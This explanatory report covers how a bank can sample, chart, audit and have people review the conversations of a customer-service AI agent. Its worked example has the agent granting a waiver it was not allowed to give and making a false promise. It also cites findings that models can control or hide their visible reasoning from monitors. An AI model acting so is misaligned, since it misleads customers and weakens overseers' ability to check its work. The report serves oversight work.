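The bank can choose how many conversations to read in each group. The classical method, *Neyman allocation*, sets this number in proportion to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate r, the standard deviation is √(r(1 − r)), which is 0.26 among the flagged conversations and 0.02 among the unflagged. The flagged group should therefore get 22% of the labels, although it has only 2% of the conversations. In theory, about 6,500 labels then give the same precision as 20,000 random ones, a large saving when each conversation takes half an hour to read. Dividing the labels in proportion to group size would save only about 6% of them.

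The weak point of this plan is the unflagged group. Reviewers would read about 5,000 unflagged conversations and expect to find two violations, each of which would count as nearly 200 in the estimate of missed violations. They could easily find none, or four, and the usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with so few cases. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026), in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, suggest at least 50 human labels per group before using standard intervals. That is sensible for common outcomes, but a random sample of 50 conversations from this bank would contain no violations 90% of the time. For rare violations, the number of violations found matters more than the number of conversations read, and the bank should use an exact interval designed for small counts.

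If the judge gives a score rather than a yes or no, the bank can make more groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on human judgments of chatbot answers and on 19 question-answering systems. Once they had sorted the answers into ten groups by score, the best linear correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. A bank can therefore get most of the benefit from good sampling and a weighted average alone.

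Liu and colleagues also show that uneven sampling can make an estimate less accurate. For one system, the software rated the answers in its top group as almost certain to be good, so the allocation rule gave that group five labels instead of 25. People found that 23% of those answers were bad, and the mean squared error of the estimate rose by 72%. A bank that relies too heavily on its judge's confidence scores would likewise read too few of its unflagged conversations, so banks should set a minimum number to read in every group.

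*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that has run daily for over a year and gives each item its own chance of selection. An item that a risk model scores as ten times as risky is about ten times as likely to be sampled, but it counts only a tenth as much in the estimate, which keeps the estimate unbiased. This raised the share of violations in the samples six- to elevenfold. In a simulation, moderate weighting narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but the interval was almost three times as wide with very strong weighting as with moderate weighting, because one violation in an item scored as safe then has a very large effect on the total.

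The bank with the late-fee agent could use missed payments, long conversations or repeated contacts as signs of risk in the same way. It should include some signs that the judge doesn't use, because those are more likely to flag violations the judge misses.

### When reviewers find nothing

Finding no violations in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If the true violation rate is π, the chance of finding none in n random conversations is (1 − π)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for π gives about 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. *Missing data as data* credits this *rule of three* to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials with more than 30 patients in which none had a particular side effect.

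If a random sample of 300 conversations contains no violations, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1%. To lower this upper limit to 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 conversations without a violation, and even a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 violations in a month with a million conversations. A sample of 300 from the bank in the example would contain no violations 55% of the time, so a clean result from a sample that small is weak evidence that violations are rare.

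The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every violation. If they miss one in five, the limit after 300 clean conversations is 1.25% rather than 1%. The rule applies only to a random sample. If the bank reviewed three thousand conversations about account balances and found no violations, it would still know nothing about how its agent handles hardship.

### Has the agent got worse?

The number of violations in a sample varies from week to week even if nothing changes. Since the 1920s, factories have used *control charts* to distinguish this ordinary variation from a real change. The bank plots each week's count and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the usual count. If reviewers read 5,000 random conversations a week, they will find ten violations on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a week with 20 or more is above the upper limit.

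Limits this wide keep false alarms rare. At the usual 5% significance level, a bank that tested for a change every week would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With limits at three standard deviations, each chart shows a false increase about once every five or six years. A bank with 40 charts, one for each rule, would still see a false increase every couple of months if the counts were similar.

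However, the chart can be slow to detect an increase. If the violation rate doubled, the chart would have about an even chance of raising the alarm in the first week. If the rate rose by 50%, the alarm would take eight weeks on average. A *cumulative sum chart* catches these smaller changes sooner. Each week the bank adds the number of violations above 12 to a running total, or subtracts the shortfall, without letting the total fall below zero. If the bank sets the alarm to go off when the total passes ten, it will usually catch a 50% rise in about four weeks.

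During those weeks, about 1,000 extra customers a month suffer a violation. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) introduces another approach, which lets a bank combine the judge's verdicts with human labels and keep testing as new conversations arrive, without the build-up of false alarms that repeated testing usually causes.

The bank should also chart the judge's flags, because there are enough of them to reveal a change quickly. It would expect about 5,390 a week, with limits only about 220 above and below. If the violation rate doubled, the judge would raise around 390 more flags, enough to cross the upper limit at once. But it would raise about 500 more if its specificity fell from 98% to 97.8%, so the bank couldn't tell from the chart alone whether violations had risen or the judge had become less accurate.

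Actual weekly figures also vary more than these calculations predict. Dobi and colleagues found that changes in topic mix and label quality often moved Pinterest's daily figures more than sampling error did. The bank should therefore set its limits from several months of its own data.

### Agent, judge or customers?

When a chart raises an alarm, the bank has to find out what changed. Three comparisons usually separate the likely causes.

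| What changed | Judge's verdicts on old, human-marked conversations | Human-marked violation rate within each type of conversation | Overall flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got worse | Same | Higher | Usually higher |
| The judge became stricter | More flags | Same | Higher |
| More customers have difficult problems | Same | Same | Usually higher |

The bank can check the judge first by keeping a few thousand human-marked conversations and having the judge mark them every week. The conversations stay the same, so if the verdicts change, the judge has changed, perhaps because a vendor updated its model. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of weekly disease surveillance, uses the Rogan-Gladen correction assuming the test's accuracy stays constant. That assumption is fairly safe for a laboratory test but less safe for an LLM judge, whose accuracy can change suddenly.

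An unchanged judge can still make more mistakes on a new version of the agent, as Fiedler's comparison suggests. This won't show up in the old conversations, so people also need to mark some new ones. After an alarm, Pinterest's team similarly reruns the labelling on the same items and has experts check the ones that affect the estimate most before it accepts that violations have really increased.

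A change in the mix of conversations can raise the overall violation rate, which is easy to mistake for the agent getting worse. Suppose 80% of conversations are simple enquiries with a violation rate of 0.05%, and 20% are about money trouble, with a rate of 0.8%. The overall rate is 0.2%. If a recession doubles the share of conversations about money trouble to 40%, the overall rate rises to 0.35%, although the agent handles each type as before. To allow for this, the bank can apply this month's violation rate for each type to last month's mix of conversations, which in this example still gives 0.2%.

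So the engineers didn't break anything, but the number of customers affected by a violation has still risen from 2,000 to 3,500 a month. The bank has to respond, for instance by passing more conversations about money trouble to staff.

If the judge and the mix of conversations are unchanged and people find more violations within the same type of conversation, the agent has probably got worse. The bank can confirm this by rerunning its simulated customers and checking what changed that week. The reviewers may also have become stricter, which the bank can check by adding some old conversations to their queue without telling them.

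### Small groups

Testing for equal treatment takes much more data than estimating an overall rate. Suppose 5% of the bank's customers have limited English, and the bank wants to know whether the agent commits violations against them more often. A random sample of 20,000 conversations will include about 1,000 of theirs. At the ordinary rate of 0.2%, reviewers would expect two violations. If the true rate for this group were twice as high, they would expect four. But even at the ordinary rate, they would find four or more by chance about one time in seven.

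The bank would need nearly 12,000 conversations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had doubled. That is almost a quarter of the 50,000 that customers with limited English have in a month. The bank could sample more of their conversations, combine several months, or both. It could also compare something more common, such as offers of hardship help. As calculated earlier, about 400 relevant conversations from each group are enough to detect a difference between offer rates of 60% and 50%.

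Comparing groups by the judge's verdicts on all 50,000 conversations can be misleading, because the judge may be less accurate for some groups. Suppose the agent treats customers with limited English the same as everyone else, but the judge's specificity is 97% for them and 98% for other customers. The judge would flag 3.2% of conversations with limited-English customers and 2.2% of the rest. If the bank then applied the Rogan-Gladen correction with a specificity of 98% for everyone, it would estimate a violation rate of 1.5% for customers with limited English, more than seven times the true rate. Edwards and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each group when a test's accuracy differs between groups. To do that, the bank would still need many human-marked conversations from the small group.

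Checking many groups and rules also produces false alarms. If the bank makes five comparisons between groups for each of 40 rules, it makes 200 comparisons, and about ten will look significant at the 5% level even if the agent treats everyone equally. The bank should decide in advance which comparisons matter most, such as hardship offers and access to a human, and confirm any other gap in a new sample before treating it as real.

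A finding of "no significant difference" does not prove that customers are treated equally. If reviewers find two violations in 1,000 conversations with customers who have limited English, the 95% interval for their violation rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.7%. The true rate could be much lower than other customers' or more than three times as high, and a compliance report should give that range instead of saying that the bank found no evidence of a problem.

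## What must be recorded so that a conversation can be reconstructed?

Suppose the late-fee conversation took place on 3 March 2026, and in November an examiner, an official who inspects banks, asks the bank to explain it. By then the vendor has updated the model twice and the bank has rewritten its policy. The transcript shows what the borrower and the agent wrote, but not whether the agent had seen the earlier waiver, which policy was in force, or whether anyone corrected the false promise. To answer those questions, the bank needs an *audit trail*, a preserved, tamper-evident record from which an outsider can establish what happened and under which controls.

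### The record of the late-fee conversation

The audit trail might look like this.

| Time | Event | What the audit trail keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Chat opens | Conversation number; versions of the agent, model, instructions (31) and policy (14); the AI notice as displayed |
| 10:02:40 | Borrower complains and asks for a waiver | Her message; complaint screen ran, score 0.41, threshold 0.50, no complaint opened |
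| 10:03:25 | Identity check | "Passed", as reported by the login system |
| 10:03:31 | Account look-up | The request and the result: payment nine days late, last waiver on 2 August 2025 |
| 10:03:34 | Policy search | The search words and the passages found: the one-waiver rule, but nothing on credit reporting |
| 10:03:38 | Fee waiver | $35, granted; agent's permission: up to $50 without approval; fee-history check: none installed |
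| 10:03:45 | Reply | The exact text displayed; reply check did not run; no escalation requested or made |
| 4 March | Automated review | Version of the LLM judge, its verdict on each rule and the words it quoted |
| 5 March | Correction | Reviewer's name and decision, the letter to the borrower, the complaint record opened late |

The bank can store each version of its instructions and policy once and put the version number in each record, so it doesn't have to copy the full text into a million records a month.

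The examiner first asks why the agent granted a second waiver. The look-up returned the waiver of 2 August and the search returned the one-a-year rule, so the agent had the facts it needed and still granted the waiver wrongly. The bank had also decided not to give the waiver tool a check of its own. The agent made the false promise because the search never found the credit-reporting rules and the agent answered without them, so the engineers need to repair the search.

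The complaint screen ran but scored the borrower's message just below the threshold. If the bank had recorded only the checks that raised a flag, the examiner couldn't have told whether the screen had narrowly missed the message or had been switched off. Firms should therefore record a result for every check, even if the result is "passed" or "did not run".

The examiner also wants to know whether the borrower knew she was talking to AI. The best evidence is a confirmation from the chat page that the notice appeared, because an instruction to display it doesn't show that she saw it. The last two rows show whether anyone corrected the problem. The version numbers and search results also help the bank start a look-back review by finding other borrowers who may have received the same promise.

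### Joining up the systems

FINRA warns that an agent's many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. Even this short conversation involved a chat page, the agent's software, the model vendor, the login system, the account system and the complaints register. Each keeps its own log, and unless the logs share an identifier, someone has to compare times and guess which entries belong together.

W3C's *Trace Context* is a web standard for passing such an identifier from one system to the next in a header, a line of data attached to each request. http.dev's *Traceparent* lists the header's four fields: a version, a trace ID, the ID of the step that sent the request, and flags. Each system reads the header, records its own step (a *span*), puts that step's ID in the header and passes the header on. The trace ID stays the same, so the bank can later collect every span with that ID and arrange them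 in a tree, from the agent's request to the entry in the fee ledger.

A trace usually covers one request, so a chat with ten customer messages may produce ten traces. A conversation ID links them. If the borrower then phones a branch, the call will probably have neither a trace ID nor the conversation ID, and the bank has to link it to the chat through her customer number or a case number.

The systems also need to use the same names for the same facts. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, has naming conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's version, the conversation ID, the model the software requested and the model that answered. The last two can differ when the bank requests a model by a general name and the vendor chooses the dated version. *Semantic conventions for generative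 client AI spans* has fields for retrieved documents and for each tool's inputs and results. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, describes another part of the conventions that attaches an evaluator's score and explanation to a reply. A bank could store its LLM judge's verdicts there.

The conventions aren't finished. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository, which had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) reported on 4 December that everything in the repository still had the status "Development" and that field names could change. A bank can use the conventions now, but it should record which version each log follows. Otherwise, if a field is renamed, a search for the new name will miss older conversations.

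The default settings are a bigger problem for a regulated firm because they suit engineers who monitor speed and cost. OpenTelemetry records instructions, customer messages, replies, and tool inputs and results only if the developer asks for them. Many firms also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A bank that kept the default settings could have precise timings for the late-fee conversation but no record of what was said. For live systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting a reference to it in the trace. The software can save the content this way even when it discards the trace.

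In the April 2026 version, the standard fields for agent runs and tool calls included none for the policy version, the agent's permissions or the disclosures shown, so a bank would have to add its own. Traces cover only the software that engineers have set up to produce them. Wang gives the example of a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and the model vendor. It records the model calls that pass through it but can't record calls that the agent makes directly to a tool.

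Comparing the traces with other records, such as the fee ledger, can reveal gaps in the audit trail. If the ledger lists 600 waivers by the agent in a month and the traces contain only 590, ten are missing.

### Showing that nobody changed the record

The examiner might reasonably ask whether the bank edited the record after the complaint. US brokers have faced this question for decades under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* gives them two options for electronic records. They can use write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep a complete, time-stamped history of every change and deletion, including who made it where that applies, from which they can re-create the original. The SEC said the second option would let many brokers use the systems they already have for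 ordinary business.

A *hash chain* makes changes visible in either kind of storage and takes little computation. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In a chain, the software computes each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so every fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.

In a toy version, the chain starts at 100. Each step multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits. Suppose an employee changes "7 months" to "17 months" to make the second waiver look permitted.

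| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Months since last waiver: 7 (changed to 17) | 107 | 117 |
| Dollars waived: 35 | 352 | 662 |
| Complaints opened: 0 | 912 | 522 |

When the employee changed one entry, all three fingerprints changed. This toy example is easy to cheat, since replacing 7 with 1,007 would leave every fingerprint unchanged. Real chains use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same fingerprint.

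The chain is only useful if someone who doesn't control the log holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. Otherwise, an administrator who controls the whole log could change the 7, recompute every fingerprint from that entry on, and leave a chain that looks intact. If the software sends the latest fingerprint to internal audit every night, the auditors can recompute the chain and check whether anyone has since altered, removed or reordered the entries it covers.

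A hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent's software had recorded "17 months" by mistake, the chain would preserve the mistake. The identity result in the table therefore comes from the login system, and the waiver should come from the fee ledger. The chain also shows no break if the software never recorded a conversation. A fingerprint can reveal a change but can't restore the original text, so a hash chain alone doesn't satisfy the SEC's second option.

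### How long to keep it

Retention rules differ by sector, and most of them predate AI agents.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What to keep, and for how long | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US brokers | Business communications and any approvals, 3 years; compliance and procedures manuals, 3 years after last use | Write-once storage or a full change history |
| FINRA Rule 4511 | US brokers | FINRA records with no other set period, 6 years | Same as Rule 17a-4 |
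| SEC Rule 204-2 | US investment advisers | Required records, at least 5 years | Electronic storage with safeguards against loss and alteration |
| Regulation F | US collection agencies | Evidence of compliance or noncompliance, 3 years after the last collection activity; call recordings, 3 years after the call | Any accurate, accessible format |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health providers, health plans and their vendors | Activity logs, no stated period; required documentation, 6 years | Systems must record activity involving electronic health data |
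| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI | Automatic logs under their control, at least 6 months | Logs that the system generates itself |

Brokers must keep communications easily accessible for the first two years and be able to produce any record immediately, in both human-readable and usable electronic form. FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* adds a default retention period of six years for records that the SEC's rules don't cover. Regulation F requires a collection agency to keep any call recordings it makes, including those of its AI agent, but doesn't require it to record calls. The AI Act's logging duties for uses such as credit scoring have been postponed to December 2027.

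The bank in the example isn't a broker or a collection agency, and an agent that only handles late fees isn't high-risk, so none of these rules covers the conversation. In the US, the bank would still have to keep evidence of compliance with the main consumer-credit disclosure rules for two years, and in the UK it would have to keep its record of the complaint for three years.

The evidence may be useful for longer than these minimum periods. A false promise can go unnoticed for a year or more, and the CFPB can sue up to three years after it discovers a violation. It seems sensible to keep the complete record for at least three years, and longer during a dispute.

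The bank has to keep its old instructions and policies longer than the conversations. If it stops using version 31 in December 2026 and keeps conversations for three years, it will need that version until December 2029. Rule 17a-4 similarly requires manuals to be kept for three years after their last use.

An older provision of the rule also deals with software that changes. Brokers produce reports to look for unusual activity in customer accounts. If a broker has changed its computer system and can no longer reproduce a recent report, it must be able to give regulators the parameters it used for that report. The provision covers only those reports, but the same logic applies to an AI agent, because the bank can keep the agent's settings even after the model is no longer available.

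### Which prompts and drafts count as records?

The duty to keep records is clearest for messages that reach a customer. FINRA's *Books and Records* lists chat messages among the business communications that brokers must keep. Skadden's *How and When SEC Recordkeeping Rules May Apply to AI-Generated Content* (2024) concludes that AI-generated text sent by email or chat must be kept if its subject falls within the rules. Plyler (2025), in *FINRA highlights trends and risks in member firms use of GenAI*, adds that the firm must review and keep a chatbot's messages whichever FINRA category they fall into.

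Each reply depends partly on text the customer never sees, such as the agent's instructions, the retrieved passages and any drafts that a check blocked. Saurack's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) said in July that neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided whether a prompt or its output is a record. An industry panel that month found no AI-specific retention rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026).

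In *AI Prompts and Responses*, Diamond and Sheridan consider whether a compliance officer who asks ChatGPT to draft a supervisory procedure must keep the exchange. On one view, the prompt is a command to software, much like a search query, and not a communication with anyone. In addition, Rule 17a-4 covers only communications about a broker's "business as such", and drafting a compliance procedure may not qualify.

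On the other view, the prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may read it, and FINRA already treats AI-generated messages to the public as the firm's communications. An examiner would also see from the exchange how the firm arrived at its procedure, which is the kind of evidence the rule exists to preserve. The "business as such" argument has looked weaker since February 2026, when a federal court in Illinois rejected a brokerage firm's use of it for text messages, some of them about compliance.

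Whether a customer-facing agent's text counts as a communication under Rule 17a-4 probably depends on the type of text. A blocked draft is hard to call a communication because nobody received it. The agent's instructions are closer to a sales script, which the rule includes in its definition of communications. That reading is untested, and a broker could argue that instructions to software are not a sales script.

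Diamond and Sheridan doubt that the SEC's current leadership would seek large fines over unsaved prompts, but they advise cautious firms to restrict staff to approved platforms that save the prompts. Saurack suggests treating AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default. He also recommends keeping a version history for any AI that a firm uses in supervision, which would include an LLM judge.

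The practical reasons for keeping retrieved passages and blocked drafts are stronger than the legal ones. The bank needs the passages to explain the false promise, and the drafts to show that its reply check had ever stopped anything. But keeping both gives the bank more text to protect, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it. A bank could reasonably keep the passages for as long as it keeps the conversation and delete blocked drafts sooner, unless a rule or an open dispute requires it to keep them.

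### When privacy law pulls the other way

A complete audit trail is also a collection of sensitive personal data. This borrower gave her date of birth and mentioned losing her job, and another might describe an illness. Saurack explains that under the SEC's amended Regulation S-P, brokers and other covered firms must notify customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their data, even if it happened at a vendor. Sending a vendor a copy of every trace adds another place where such access could occur.

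EU and UK law require a firm to keep only the personal data it needs (*data minimisation*), and for no longer than necessary. People can ask a firm to delete their data, but the firm can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or is required by law to keep it. If the borrower asked a UK bank to delete everything, the bank could keep the complaint record, but it would find it much harder to justify keeping a second copy of the chat in an engineer's debugging tool. To delete that copy, the bank would have to know where it is.

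InvestmentNews' *AI gives reason for advisors to keep client records longer* (2026) reports that advisers who used to delete client records after five years now see value in feeding them to AI systems. A duty to keep records for examiners doesn't justify keeping them for AI use, and in Europe a firm would need a separate legal basis.

The bank can avoid much of the conflict by keeping only the result when a check uses personal details, as it does for the automated review. It can also give engineers the trace without the customer's words, let a few compliance staff open the full content, and log each time they do.

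Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so the usual solution is to store the message elsewhere and put only its fingerprint in the chain. When the bank deletes the message, the fingerprint remains and the chain still works. However, the fingerprint of a short personal detail, such as a date of birth, can reveal that detail. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so a computer could fingerprint all of them almost instantly and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the message before computing the fingerprint, and deleting the number along with the message.

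### Why the bank can't just run it again

A firm cannot reliably reconstruct a conversation by rerunning the model on the saved inputs, because language models usually choose each word with some randomness and can give different answers to the same inputs. Some vendors let customers set a *seed*, the number from which the random choices start, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

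The same prompt can produce different answers even with the randomness turned off. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can slightly change a sum. In ordinary software, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A vendor processes many customers' requests together, and the order of the additions can depend on how many requests there are. When two words are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that word. The vendor may also have retired the model. A new run therefore can't replace the saved reply as evidence of what the borrower read.

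Reruns can still show how often something happens. The bank should give the model the recorded tool results, because a rerun with live tools could waive another fee. If the agent makes the false promise one time in fifty with these inputs, the bank needs about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

The bank can also change one input at a time. If it adds the credit-reporting rules to the retrieved passages and the promise disappears from the next few hundred runs, the missing passage was very probably the cause.

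Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the trace may contain that reasoning or a vendor's summary of it. The reasoning is text generated by the same model and can leave out whatever actually influenced the answer, so it could mislead an examiner who takes it for an explanation. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

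The reasoning is still worth keeping as a clue. If the late-fee trace contains the words "last waiver over a year ago", the bank has reason to suspect a counting error and can test for one by rerunning the conversation with different waiver dates.

### Records that a vendor holds

Much of this evidence may be stored on a vendor's computers. Rule 17a-4 requires an outside company that keeps a broker's required records to give the SEC a signed undertaking that the records belong to the broker and that it will surrender them promptly on request. The vendor can give a different undertaking if the broker can open and copy the electronic records at any time without the vendor's help. A bank outside the rule can write similar terms into its contract.

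Vendors may be less willing to share their own instructions to the model or the details of their search software, which they regard as trade secrets. As a compromise, the vendor can give the bank a fingerprint of each version of its hidden instructions on the day that version goes live. In a dispute, the vendor shows the text to the examiner in confidence, and the examiner checks that it matches the fingerprint.

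Records are most at risk when a vendor contract ends. Suppose the bank changed vendors in June 2026 and the old vendor deleted its logs 30 days later. When the examiner asks about the late-fee conversation in November, the bank might have only the transcript. The bank should copy the vendor's logs to its own storage every day, because a vendor that has lost the contract or gone bankrupt has little reason to help. The copy needs to include the text of old instructions and policies, the judge's verdicts and any decryption keys. Once a year, the bank can pick an old conversation and have someone who never worked on the agent rebuild it from these copies, without the vendor's software.

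## What can human reviewers do when agents handle most conversations?

A bank whose AI agent has a million conversations a month can't have people read them all, but it still needs people for six jobs. These jobs fit roughly into the five roles Mills describes for people who work with AI, as follows.

| Job | Role on Mills's scale | What the person needs to see | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
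| Take over a conversation | Operator: uses AI as a tool, perhaps to summarise the chat | The whole chat, including anything the agent promised | Settle the customer's problem |
| Maintain the scorecard | Collaborator: drafts criteria together with AI | New rules, and cases on which reviewers disagreed | Change the criteria |
| Judge flagged cases | Consultant: AI recommends, the person decides | The quoted words, the rule and the account records | Confirm or dismiss the flag, order a correction |
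| Approve risky actions | Approver: AI prepares, the person authorises | The proposed action and the facts it depends on | Approve, change or refuse |
| Decide whether to stop the agent | Observer: AI acts, the person monitors | Violation rates and open faults | Switch off a tool, a topic or the whole agent |
| Label random samples | None | The chat, trace and account records, but not the LLM judge's verdict | Mark violations |

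Labelling random samples doesn't scale because reviewers should work without seeing the AI judge's verdict. Reviewers who have seen it are more likely to repeat the judge's mistakes, which the sample is meant to reveal.

Mills warns that a firm must do more than say a person is "in the loop". It has to define what that person should do, what information they get, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how they escalate. Suppose the late-fee agent had needed a supervisor's approval for the waiver. If the supervisor's screen had shown only "Waive $35 for a customer in difficulty?", she would probably have clicked yes. She would also have needed to see the fee history, which showed a waiver seven months earlier.

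The reviewer also needs few enough requests to think about each one. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention to them, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". Code can apply the waiver limit, so the bank should leave her the decisions that need judgement, such as an unusual repayment plan.

### How many reviewers does it take?

The judge in the earlier example raises 21,560 flags a month, most of them false alarms. At six minutes each, reading them takes 2,156 hours, so the bank needs a little over 14 full-time reviewers if each works 150 hours a month. Six minutes is realistic only if the judge quotes the words that broke the rule. People took about half an hour to review a whole voice conversation, and at that rate the bank would need 72 reviewers.

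The bank also has to read about 5,000 unflagged conversations. Each takes half an hour because there are no quoted words to check, so the work adds 2,500 hours, or nearly 17 more reviewers. This reading is how the bank learns what the judge misses, but a manager looking for savings would be tempted to cut it first.

Ranking the flags by severity reduces the load a lot.

| Type of flag | Flags | Share read | Hours |
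|---|---|---|---|
| False statements, wrong payments, exposed private data | 3,000 | All | 300 |
| Missed complaints and hardship offers | 6,000 | A random 25% | 150 |
| Everything else | 12,560 | A random 5% | 63 |

This takes 513 hours, enough work for between three and four reviewers. If 7.4% of the flags in each group are correct, the reviewers will find about 380 violations and leave about 1,220 unread, in addition to the 400 that the judge never flagged. The random samples let the bank estimate how many violations it leaves unread, but the affected customers get no correction. If the judge had noticed only the missing hardship offer in the late-fee conversation, there would be a 75% chance that nobody read the conversation.

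Filtering the flags with a second judge, as described earlier, looks like a better tradeoff because two people could read the 2,518 flags that remain. Reviewers should also read a few hundred of the dismissed flags each month to check that the second judge isn't dismissing real violations.

An agent's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases and 29.6% of the second's. Presumably the second system was better at indicating which of its answers were doubtful.

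### What compliance teams do now

Most compliance teams are much smaller than 14 people. The Investment Adviser Association's *Survey* (2026) drew responses from 411 US investment advisers in April and May, and 45% of them had compliance teams of two to five people. Although 72% had increased their compliance testing of AI, only 48% had a formal policy for human oversight of AI outputs. Only 37% had procedures for testing those outputs, and 14% had updated their incident plans to cover AI.

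These gaps are less alarming than they look because only 10% of the firms allow client-facing or external uses of AI (Almazora, 2026, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers*). The association ran the survey with ACA Group and Yuter Compliance Consulting, which sell compliance services and have an interest in finding gaps. The respondents were the three organisations' members, clients and contacts, and the survey didn't cover banks or insurers.

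*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 74% depended primarily on human evaluation and 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### How well do people notice mistakes?

People tend to accept what software suggests and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered advice with errors planted in three of the six recommendations, and their diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the other half's. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output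 critically.

Experience doesn't fully protect people either. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical research, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 45.5% of mammograms correctly, down from 82.3%, and inexperienced readers rated 19.8% correctly, down from 79.7%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone won't prevent it.

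The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. If a bank's reviewer can confirm an AI judge's verdicts with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule one, she will probably confirm some that she should overrule.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies with strong effects had used online workers with no stake in the answer. In debt collection, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people check whether a case against a debtor meets each legal requirement. Accuracy rose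 by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than 25%. Checking these cases is closer to a bank reviewer's work than reading mammograms is. The assistant also cited the evidence for its answers, and the bank's judge should do the same.

Rare faults are also easier to miss. In experiments where people search images for a target, they miss it far more often when it seldom appears. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, this effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and it has proved hard to reduce. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared targets that appeared in 10% and 50% of searches and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. In the bank's unflagged sample, about one conversation in 2,500 contains a violation. The size of the effect may differ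 between reading chats and searching images, but reviewers of that sample probably find it very hard to stay alert.

Reviewers can feel confident even when they have missed an agent's errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an AI coding agent that sometimes made errors the visible checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such errors. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on the others, so a bank might learn more from review times than from reviewers' confidence.

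Participants fixed half of the hidden errors that came right after an obvious failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but seeing an obvious failure seems to keep people alert only briefly.

Better review displays may not make reviewers much more accurate. In three user studies of people checking an agent's work, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display helped them find errors faster and feel more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A bank that buys new review software should therefore compare how many violations its reviewers catch before and after, rather than ask whether they like it.

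### Do reviewers agree with each other?

If two careful reviewers often disagree about the same conversation, the scorecard is probably unclear. Their raw agreement rate is misleading when violations are rare, so the bank also needs Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations and each marks two violations, with one in common. They agree on 998 conversations, or 99.8%. Chance alone would produce 99.6% agreement (0.998² + 0.002²), so kappa is (0.998 − 0.996) / (1 − 0.996), or about 0.5. If they had marked no violations in common, they would still have agreed on 99.6% of conversations, but kappa would be about zero.

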